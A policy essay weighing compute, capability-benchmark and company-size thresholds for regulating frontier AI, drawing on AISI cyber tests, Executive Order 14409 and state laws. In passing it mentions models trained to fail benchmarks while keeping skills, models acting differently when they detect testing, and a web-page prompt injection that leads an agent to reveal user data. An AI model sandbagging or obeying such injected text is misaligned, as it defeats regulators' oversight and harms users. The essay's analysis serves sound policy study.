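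This advice has aged quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely heavily on other methods that can use significant compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later EU study that Heim co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The study acknowledges that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

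### What a developer knows in advance and what outsiders can check

A regulator who wants precautions during training needs a trigger that works before training starts. One such precaution is securing the model's weights, since a thief could use a dangerous model before its developer had finished testing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) accepts that basing scrutiny on a model's abilities would be more direct. But developers often learn about those abilities only after training the model, or after releasing it. They can estimate compute when they plan the run. Forecasts of a model's abilities are much less reliable, and forecasters disagree widely.

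Supporters also think outsiders can check a compute figure. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so they already hold most of the information the hardware formula needs. They could confirm a total without seeing the developer's data or the design of its model. Only a few cloud companies are large enough to host a frontier run, which would make monitoring simpler. Even if checking is feasible, somebody still needs a legal right to see the records, and when a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside provider to ask. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to build verification into the chips, which would help in such cases.

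According to Transformer, a company is very unlikely to hide a large run, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of getting caught. This is a good answer to concerns about outright concealment, but a company could still report honestly and choose a counting method that puts it under the threshold, as the examples above show.

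Heim and Koessler make the stronger argument that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer can stay below the threshold only by giving up some of the ability that worries the regulator. A developer facing a benchmark threshold, by contrast, could train its model to score badly on the test while keeping the underlying skill. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion, but it can still leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

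They compare compute with other possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. The entries are their own judgements, and this is a selection:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measuring | Difficulty of evading | Available before training | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
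| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Direct estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the operations, it doubles the effective compute of a run with a given number of operations. Heim and Koessler find the idea promising but advise regulators not to use it yet, because there is no agreed definition of "the same performance".

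Training compute rates only "medium" for correlation with risk, the property that matters most, but it does well on everything else in the table. The case for using it therefore depends on a second stage, in which regulators or developers apply a better measure to far fewer models.

### Why small developers stay outside

The cost of training compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount used. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. These figures understate the full cost because they assume a low hourly price for chips and leave out staff, experiments and later training. Even at these estimates, a company that can afford to cross the US threshold can probably afford to comply with some rules.

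Transformer uses this point against critics who want to drop compute thresholds and look directly at dangerous abilities. Somebody would then have to test every new model for those abilities, which would bankrupt many start-ups and leave the market to the biggest companies. If a full assessment cost $5 million, for example, it would add about 7% to the cost of a $70 million training run, but it would cost ten times as much as training a $500,000 model.

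Hammond argues similarly that testing and disclosure rules for training runs above $100 million are not a serious barrier to new competitors or a case of large companies writing rules to suit themselves. He also objects to the common view that governments should regulate only uses or risks. He writes that this approach sounds friendlier to business but often produces much broader laws, such as the EU's AI Act.

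A fixed compute threshold protects small companies less over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $35 million after about two years and $17.5 million after about four. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding a second test based on cost, as SB 1047 did. California's SB 53 similarly uses a revenue test to limit its heavier duties to large frontier developers.

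### What should follow from crossing the line

Heim and Koessler argue that a measure only loosely related to risk should trigger cheap and reversible requirements, while expensive or irreversible ones should depend on a more accurate measure. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should therefore have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. A compute threshold can also justify a few precautions from the start, such as better security for the model weights, as long as the developer may drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary.

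Transformer describes the same two-stage system, in which compute determines who is tested and only the test results can lead to restrictions. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does.

These writers want compute as a scope trigger and mostly reject it as an intervention trigger. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals that go further, either by requiring a permit before any large training run or by forbidding nearly all runs above a very high ceiling. Heim and Koessler make an exception for cloud companies. They would use a compute threshold alone to determine which large providers must check their customers' identities, because the rule would affect only a handful of firms.

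They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring system can discriminate whether its model is large or small, so rules on discrimination should apply to how the system is used. Copyright and privacy problems, negligence and crime can also arise with models of any size.

Compute can still matter in a judgement about conduct. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care has to ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a very large training run could be evidence that it was, since scaling laws give developers reason to expect more capable models from more compute. Compute would then be one fact among several, with no fixed threshold.

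Current laws only partly follow the two-stage plan. The EU's notification and testing rules fit it well, as does the chance to rebut the presumption. But the upper-tier duties to reduce risks and secure the model seem too demanding to impose on the basis of a crude filter. Heim and Koessler propose that the code of practice require stronger measures only where test results justify them. SB 53's planning and reporting duties suit a filter, but its lack of a rebuttal procedure does not. That gap matters less while the duties are light.

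### Where to put the line and when to move it

In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A regulator could set the threshold above that range, as Biden's executive order did, to cover only the next generation. This would focus attention on models whose abilities nobody had yet seen, but could miss dangers in existing ones. The EU set its threshold at the bottom of the range, which lets officials check companies' assurances about models already on sale. An even lower threshold would give a large margin of safety but burden many developers of harmless models.

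Transformer recommends first setting the threshold above the existing generation of models. If testers find nothing dangerous in the new models, the regulator would raise the threshold to the next generation, so the number of covered companies would stay small.

There are good reasons to move a threshold in either direction. According to estimates that Pistillo and colleagues cite, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is a factor of 16 over three years, so a developer could match an older 10^26 model with about 6 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same level of ability has to lower the threshold at about that pace, which brings in start-ups and universities and multiplies the number of models that officials must oversee. But society may get better at defending itself, or experience may show that models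 of a certain size are safe, and either would justify raising the threshold. Cheaper chips affect only how many companies can reach the threshold, not how dangerous a model of a given size is. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act's drafters may have confused the two when they listed "hardware efficiency" as a reason for updates.

Erben and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the threshold a narrower purpose. They advise against trying to track a fixed level of ability, and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. A fixed threshold cannot do that for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of it, so that it moves automatically. Heim and Koessler mention this option but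 would still let regulators adjust the result. The drawback of a relative threshold is that a developer cannot tell from the statute alone whether the law will cover a planned model, because that depends on what its competitors do.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend legal procedures for changing fixed thresholds quickly. Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into force before collecting public comments. It could also set a schedule for reviews, since US agencies are more likely to review their rules when a statute gives them a clear interval.

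### The filter in numbers

An example shows what a filter has to achieve. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Assume, for simplicity, that a full assessment costs $5 million per model and always finds the danger and leads to its removal. Assessing every model would cost $5 billion.

Now suppose a compute threshold selects 30 models, and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones are among them. Assessing those 30 costs $150 million. If officials had picked 30 models at random, they could have expected to find 0.3 dangerous ones, so compute does about 27 times better than chance. Compared with assessing everything, the filter saves $4.85 billion and misses two dangerous models. It is the better choice if a missed model costs society less than

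$4.85 billion ÷ 2 ≈ $2.4 billion

on average. If the threshold misses five dangerous models instead of two, that figure falls to $0.97 billion.

A dangerous model may never cause a disaster, so the cost of missing one is an expected cost. If, for example, each has a 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that does $10 billion in damage, its expected cost is $1 billion. Missing two models would then cost $2 billion, and the filter would clearly be worthwhile. Missing five would cost $5 billion, slightly more than the filter saves, so the regulator would do better to assess all 1,000 models.

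A regulator is unlikely to assess all 1,000 models, so a lower threshold is a more realistic alternative. Suppose a lower threshold selects 100 models, 9 of them dangerous. The 70 extra assessments would cost $350 million and find one more dangerous model. If that model's expected cost is $1 billion, the lower threshold is better, even though the higher one is already better than assessing every model. Supporters therefore can't justify setting the threshold at 10^26 just by showing that it saves money compared with universal testing.

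Most of the advantages that Heim and Koessler list make it cheaper, earlier or easier to identify the 30 models, but they don't help identify dangerous models among the other 970. How many dangerous models a given threshold misses depends on how well compute predicts danger, and even Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

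## The case for capability and benchmark thresholds

A regulator can test models directly for dangerous abilities instead of relying on the link between compute and danger. If officials worry that a model could break into company networks, they can have it attack a test network and see how far it gets. A law that uses the result to decide which models it covers has a capability threshold, and a benchmark threshold is one form of it.

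Heim and Koessler rated capability tests as better correlated with risk than training compute. Such tests can identify a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and they can clear a large model that lacks dangerous capabilities. They also help regulators choose precautions, because a model that is good at hacking needs different safeguards from one that is good at designing viruses. Regulators cannot tell the two apart by training compute.

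Models trained with little compute may soon make this advantage matter in practice. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of today's best models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a compute threshold would miss one trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

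### From a dangerous ability to a passing score

A law based on capability thresholds has to name a dangerous ability, a test for it and a threshold score. It also has to settle who runs the test, when they run it, and what a developer must do if its model reaches that score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models, built a test called The Last Ones that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

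Suppose a law covered any model that can take over this network. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the law covers Mythos Preview. If the model must succeed in half of its attempts, the law does not. The number of attempts matters as well. Assume that the model's true chance of success is 30% and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

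1 − 0.7ⁿ,

which is 30% for one attempt, 66% for three and 97% for ten. A low bar with many attempts makes sense here, because a real attacker can keep trying, but lawmakers would have to write that into the rule.

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, mostly stated in words. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Applying this definition requires judging how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "hardened". Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, so it stepped up its testing of safeguards.

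Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons leaves similar room for judgement. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses a test in which teams of experts worked on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its next threshold. Zvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

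A capability threshold is a per se threshold only if the law also fixes the test and the score. Otherwise it is a standard, like "drive reasonably", even though it concerns the model rather than the developer's behaviour.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the clearest attempt by a government to use a fixed capability threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats it as a response to Mythos Preview and other powerful models. In April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

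The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the process, in consultation with others. That made it due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

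The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model did, as Breaking Defense (2026) notes. The order contains no appeal procedure and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can contest its classification with evidence that includes benchmark scores.

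Very little follows from the label, however. Developers may choose to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

An earlier draft had a 90-day window. The final order also rules out using this part to justify mandatory licensing or approval of new models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists this exclusion among the order's most notable features. The benchmark therefore determines what a voluntary scheme covers but does not trigger intervention.

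Critics argue that the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that developers cannot see or contest, and that developers can decline only the second step, handing over access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. That worry has some basis, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued over it.

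The order also gives the NSA no power to demand a model from its developer. If a developer declines to take part, officials can presumably test only the versions they can access, such as the public version after its release. Public versions carry safeguards that block many hacking requests, so the model could score well below its real ability.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

There are good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. Developers sometimes train models to do well on a known test, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Developers who want to avoid coverage could instead train a model to fail. A public set of realistic hacking problems might also be useful to attackers.

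Secrecy removes much of the advantage of a fixed threshold, though. Kaplow's case for rules depends partly on people being able to find out easily what the law requires. The benchmark may work as a rule with an exact passing score for NSA staff, but a developer has to guess what it requires and so faces something closer to a standard. The developer can ask the government about a particular model but cannot check the answer.

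Outsiders cannot check the classified benchmark either. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on trust in institutions. These objections are fairly weak while a developer can ignore the label without legal consequences. They would be much stronger if Congress attached duties or penalties to the label, because a court or an independent reviewer with security clearance would then need to see the benchmark.

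### The traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar attach much heavier consequences to capabilities in a bill they introduced in September 2026, which has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if developers could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

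The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have any of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" it. Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits would be illegal. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Del Schlangen examines this part of the bill in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

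Schlangen's main objection is that the ban would reach models that people already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the leading laboratories' current models have at least two of the banned traits. He also objects that the bill would punish reckless as well as intentional violations, and that it appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

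The objection about today's models is right about the text, but the sponsors may not see this as a flaw. They want to pause advanced AI development anyway, and they cited these abilities as reasons for the bill. Whether the traits are over-inclusive depends on whether today's models are already too dangerous, which is the main point in dispute. The bill does act on what a system could do, but so does every capability threshold, including the one in Executive Order 14409, because the aim is to act before the harm occurs.

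The wording is a more serious problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. Reasonable people could disagree on whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and a prison sentence could depend on the answer. Zvi gives METR's estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic as roughly 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, so even if the law banned models that double the pace of research, it would be unclear whether Anthropic's models were covered.

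Heim and Koessler advise that crude measures such as compute should trigger only requirements that impose little burden and can be reversed, and this applies here too. An uncertain estimate of research acceleration could justify closer monitoring or a duty to report, but it is a poor basis for criminal punishment.

### How quickly models overtake the tests

Hacking tests become outdated quickly. Two years before AISI tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks until April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI's larger simulations have become outdated at least as quickly.

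| AISI test | What it simulates | Models that solved it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | A newer version of Claude Mythos, later in 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, results published in December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed, and 12 of 12 |

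The April version of Mythos failed Cooling Tower. The newer version passed it, completing every simulation AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. Its two successors solved the test in every run they completed, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. To do so, they carried out original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. A law that used solving Zero Energy as its threshold would have covered no OpenAI model in July but would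 have covered the newest one by November.

AISI has had trouble predicting the pace as well. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and the second a factor of 5.9. A regulator who planned for the slower rate would have chosen a test that was far too easy by the following year.

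How much it matters that every new model passes a test depends on what the threshold is for. If a law aims to cover the most advanced models, such a test is useless, and officials need a harder one several times a year. But if the aim is to cover models that can take over a small company's network, The Last Ones still identifies them even when every model passes. Officials will have more models to supervise, but only because more models have the ability. For this second aim, a fixed capability test stays useful longer than a fixed compute threshold, since better algorithms don't change what it takes to pass.

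Officials still need harder tests for the next level of danger, because a test that models have mastered can't measure further gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so a model much better at hacking would get the same score.

The same model did less well on tests by the AI security company Irregular. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges based on real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. A law with a 50% threshold would therefore cover GPT-6 Astra if it used ExploitBench or Irregular's easy set, but not if it used any of Irregular's harder sets. The difficulty labels are not much of a guide either, because GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose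 with the labelled difficulty, from 14% on easy to 15% on medium and 17% on hard.

### What an overall score leaves out

A law could use a broad index that combines many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index would be harder to outgrow or game than a single test, but models with nearly the same overall score can have quite different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

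Suppose lawmakers were worried about hacking, which draws heavily on programming skill, and set a threshold at an overall score of 165. The law would cover GPT-6 Astra but not Fable 5.1, which was better at software engineering. A threshold of 165 on the software engineering scores alone would cover Fable 5.1 but not GPT-6 Astra.

The gap between scores and practical ability can be larger still. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees, which none of them met (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

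The 17-point gap shows that a tie on a general index is weak evidence of a tie on anything in particular. One reason, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye, is that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. The gap does not show that Fable 5.2 is the riskier model, because Epoch AI's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, are not dangerous. A threshold aimed at a specific danger needs a test of that danger, and a law that covers several dangers needs several tests.

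Even a specific test can be narrow. To solve Zero Energy, a model had to obtain one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in a simulated network with no real users, no cloud services and nobody watching for intruders.

### When the scores arrive

Compute can be estimated before a model is trained, but test scores are available only once the model exists. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. A regulator would have had a few days at most to read the results and respond. A 30-day window, like the one in Executive Order 14409, allows more time but still begins after most of the training.

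A developer can test partly trained versions of a model, but further training may add abilities. Companies also use new models internally before release, so if testing happens just before release, a dangerous model may already have been in use for weeks or months. Heim and Koessler's two-stage system would solve much of this problem because its compute stage comes before training.

### Why the quality of the testing matters

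A score depends on both the model and elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the most that the model can do. Giving the model more time, better tools, more attempts or help from an expert can raise the score.

AISI's own tests show the effect of a larger token budget. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview kept completing more steps up to that limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens. A lower limit would have made the model look less capable.

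Zero Energy is a clearer example of how much a score can depend on the token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's estimate of the 4.7-month doubling time assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, about 3% of that median. The fastest run cost about $50, so it probably used more than 20 million tokens. A developer that limited each run to 10 million tokens would probably have seen no successes, and could truthfully have reported a score of 0 out of 12 for a model that scores 12 out of 12 with a higher limit.

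Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. AISI tested both Astra models with their protections against hacking requests switched off to measure what the models could do. A developer that left them on would measure how well the safeguards worked, and the result would look much like a lack of ability. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

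Whether a model crosses a benchmark threshold can also depend on who grades its work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard, and its makers tried replacing human graders with AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human graders accepted 6.3% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the AI grader's figure was almost three times as high. A law with a threshold at 10% would therefore cover the model if AI graded the work, but not if humans did. The makers also graded only 218 of 240 projects by Anthropic's Fable 5 before the US government restricted access to it.

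Unlike weak elicitation, which understates what a model can do, an unrealistic test can overstate it. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal servers that they should have had to work towards. AISI calls its results a minimum for what the models can do, which is right for the simulated network. The results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended real company, and Haigh warned against reading them that way.

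When a law relies on a developer's own tests, a pass shows that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions. A fail can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the developer did not try hard enough. To tell which, the regulator has to ask about the developer's conduct, including how many attempts it made, what budget and tools it provided, which safeguards were on, who graded the work and whether it tested the final version. The developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly, since a low score frees it from the law's duties.

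A capability threshold that depends on a company's tests still requires conduct-based assessment, but only of the testing. Judging whether a company tested a model thoroughly is easier than judging whether it took reasonable care in everything it did, because testing leaves records and experts can repeat it. The law could also replace parts of this judgement with rules that set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum budget. Those minimums would become outdated quickly: AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per run on its easier hacking tasks and 50 million on its harder ones.

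OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach suggests a different remedy, in which a law would presume that a model had crossed the threshold unless good tests showed otherwise. A careless tester would then gain nothing from a low score. The rule would resemble the EU's rebuttable presumption, with the developer's testing as the evidence. But officials would still have to decide what counts as a good test.

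Government testing removes much of the problem and need not be expensive. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost total about $2,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Building the test is the expensive part, but the same test can be used on many models. Regulators would need a legal right to obtain models with their safeguards off, which Executive Order 14409 does not provide, and they would need to know that they had the right version. According to Zvi, when METR studied AI research at Anthropic, the company gave it an early version of a model that was better at AI research than the released version. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution, but a company could just as easily provide a weaker one, and a regulator would have to examine the company's records to find out.

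## The case for covering developers by size

Compute and capability thresholds both require somebody to measure a model. A law can avoid this with an entity-based trigger, which covers every developer above a certain size, measured by revenue or by spending on AI research. SB 53 uses company revenue only as a second step, after its compute threshold.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making company size the main test for coverage. They argue that frontier AI laws should cover the few companies that build the most advanced systems (five to ten in the US) and address the risks of everything those companies do.

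### Why models and uses make poor targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against model-based triggers is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a question before answering it, instead of using far more training compute than it had for GPT-4, as many people had expected. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Such models also do better with more computing power and time per answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

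Training compute also gets harder to count as training methods change. If a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, they have to decide whether running it counts as training. The hardest case is a model above the threshold that helps its developer invent a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Lawmakers could write a rule for each case, but two states with the same threshold might write different rules and so cover different models.

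Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of triggers based on dangerous abilities. An early frontier AI law is partly meant to help officials learn which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them, so it makes little sense to delay the law's duties until someone finds one.

Regulating uses works poorly when training has made a model deceptive, because its users can't easily detect or fix the problem and may be the victims. Laws on uses can also burden far more people than laws on developers. Until March 2025, Texas legislators were considering a bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about things like jobs, loans and insurance. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

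### Which companies would count as large

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would not. Because planned spending counts, a well-funded new laboratory would know before its first large training run that the law covers it. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count spending on compute alone or combine spending with a test of the model.

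The idea of covering developers by size comes from financial and insurance regulation. US regulators largely supervise banks as institutions, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its own processes fail, and a bank's size affects its duties. Regulators can approve drugs individually because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. A model with hundreds of millions of users constantly faces new attacks, such as hidden instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing its user's data, so its safety depends on how well the company monitors and repairs it.

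This is a good argument for continuing supervision, but it is less useful for deciding where to set the threshold. A bank's assets are a fairly direct measure of how much damage its failure could do. Research spending shows how much a company is investing in AI, but not how many people depend on its products or how dangerous those products are.

### Duties that follow the company

Under a model-based law, a developer typically has to publish its test results with each new model, so the law must say when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would remove the need for that definition by having a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or using. The company would also report big decisions between regular reports.

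These duties would cover a company that used an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. They would also cover risks that come from several models together. For example, a developer might have a powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The combination could be alarming even if neither model is alarming alone. Other risks have little to do with any model's properties, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a trade secret that would help a foreign government build its own frontier model.

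Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse particular duties, and say they may disagree with each other about them. Their examples start with disclosure and go on to written risk protocols, outside auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The most demanding example is the constant inspection and licensing that nuclear power plants face.

Most of these benefits come from a law's duties rather than its trigger. SB 53 has a compute trigger, yet it requires large developers to report on internal use and describe how they govern themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a hybrid law like this would bring many of the same benefits, and they think it could be a sensible intermediate step. The narrower case for using size as the trigger is that the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than their models do, generalist officials can follow that list more easily, and a high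 threshold spares start-ups.

### A fixed line around the firm

A $1 billion cutoff for research spending is as much a per se threshold as one of 10^26 operations. It would cover a careful company that spends $1.1 billion and leave out a reckless one that spends $900 million. It is a cruder proxy than compute in one respect, because it doesn't distinguish between a company's strongest model and its weakest. Lawmakers would still have to update it, though probably less often than a compute threshold.

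Companies might try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this through tools such as banking regulation's tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, takes this approach. It adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, and counts AI spending regardless of how a company accounts for it.

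Bommasani and colleagues had opposed generic developer-level thresholds a month before the Carnegie paper, giving three reasons. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as China's DeepSeek showed. Some leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are small by conventional measures such as headcount. A threshold based on the whole business can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

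The last two objections apply mainly to headcount and total revenue, and Bommasani and colleagues warn specifically about customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works. Measuring size by spending on general-purpose AI research avoids much of the problem. OpenAI may have few employees for its importance, but it spends a great deal on AI, while an oil company trying out chatbots does not.

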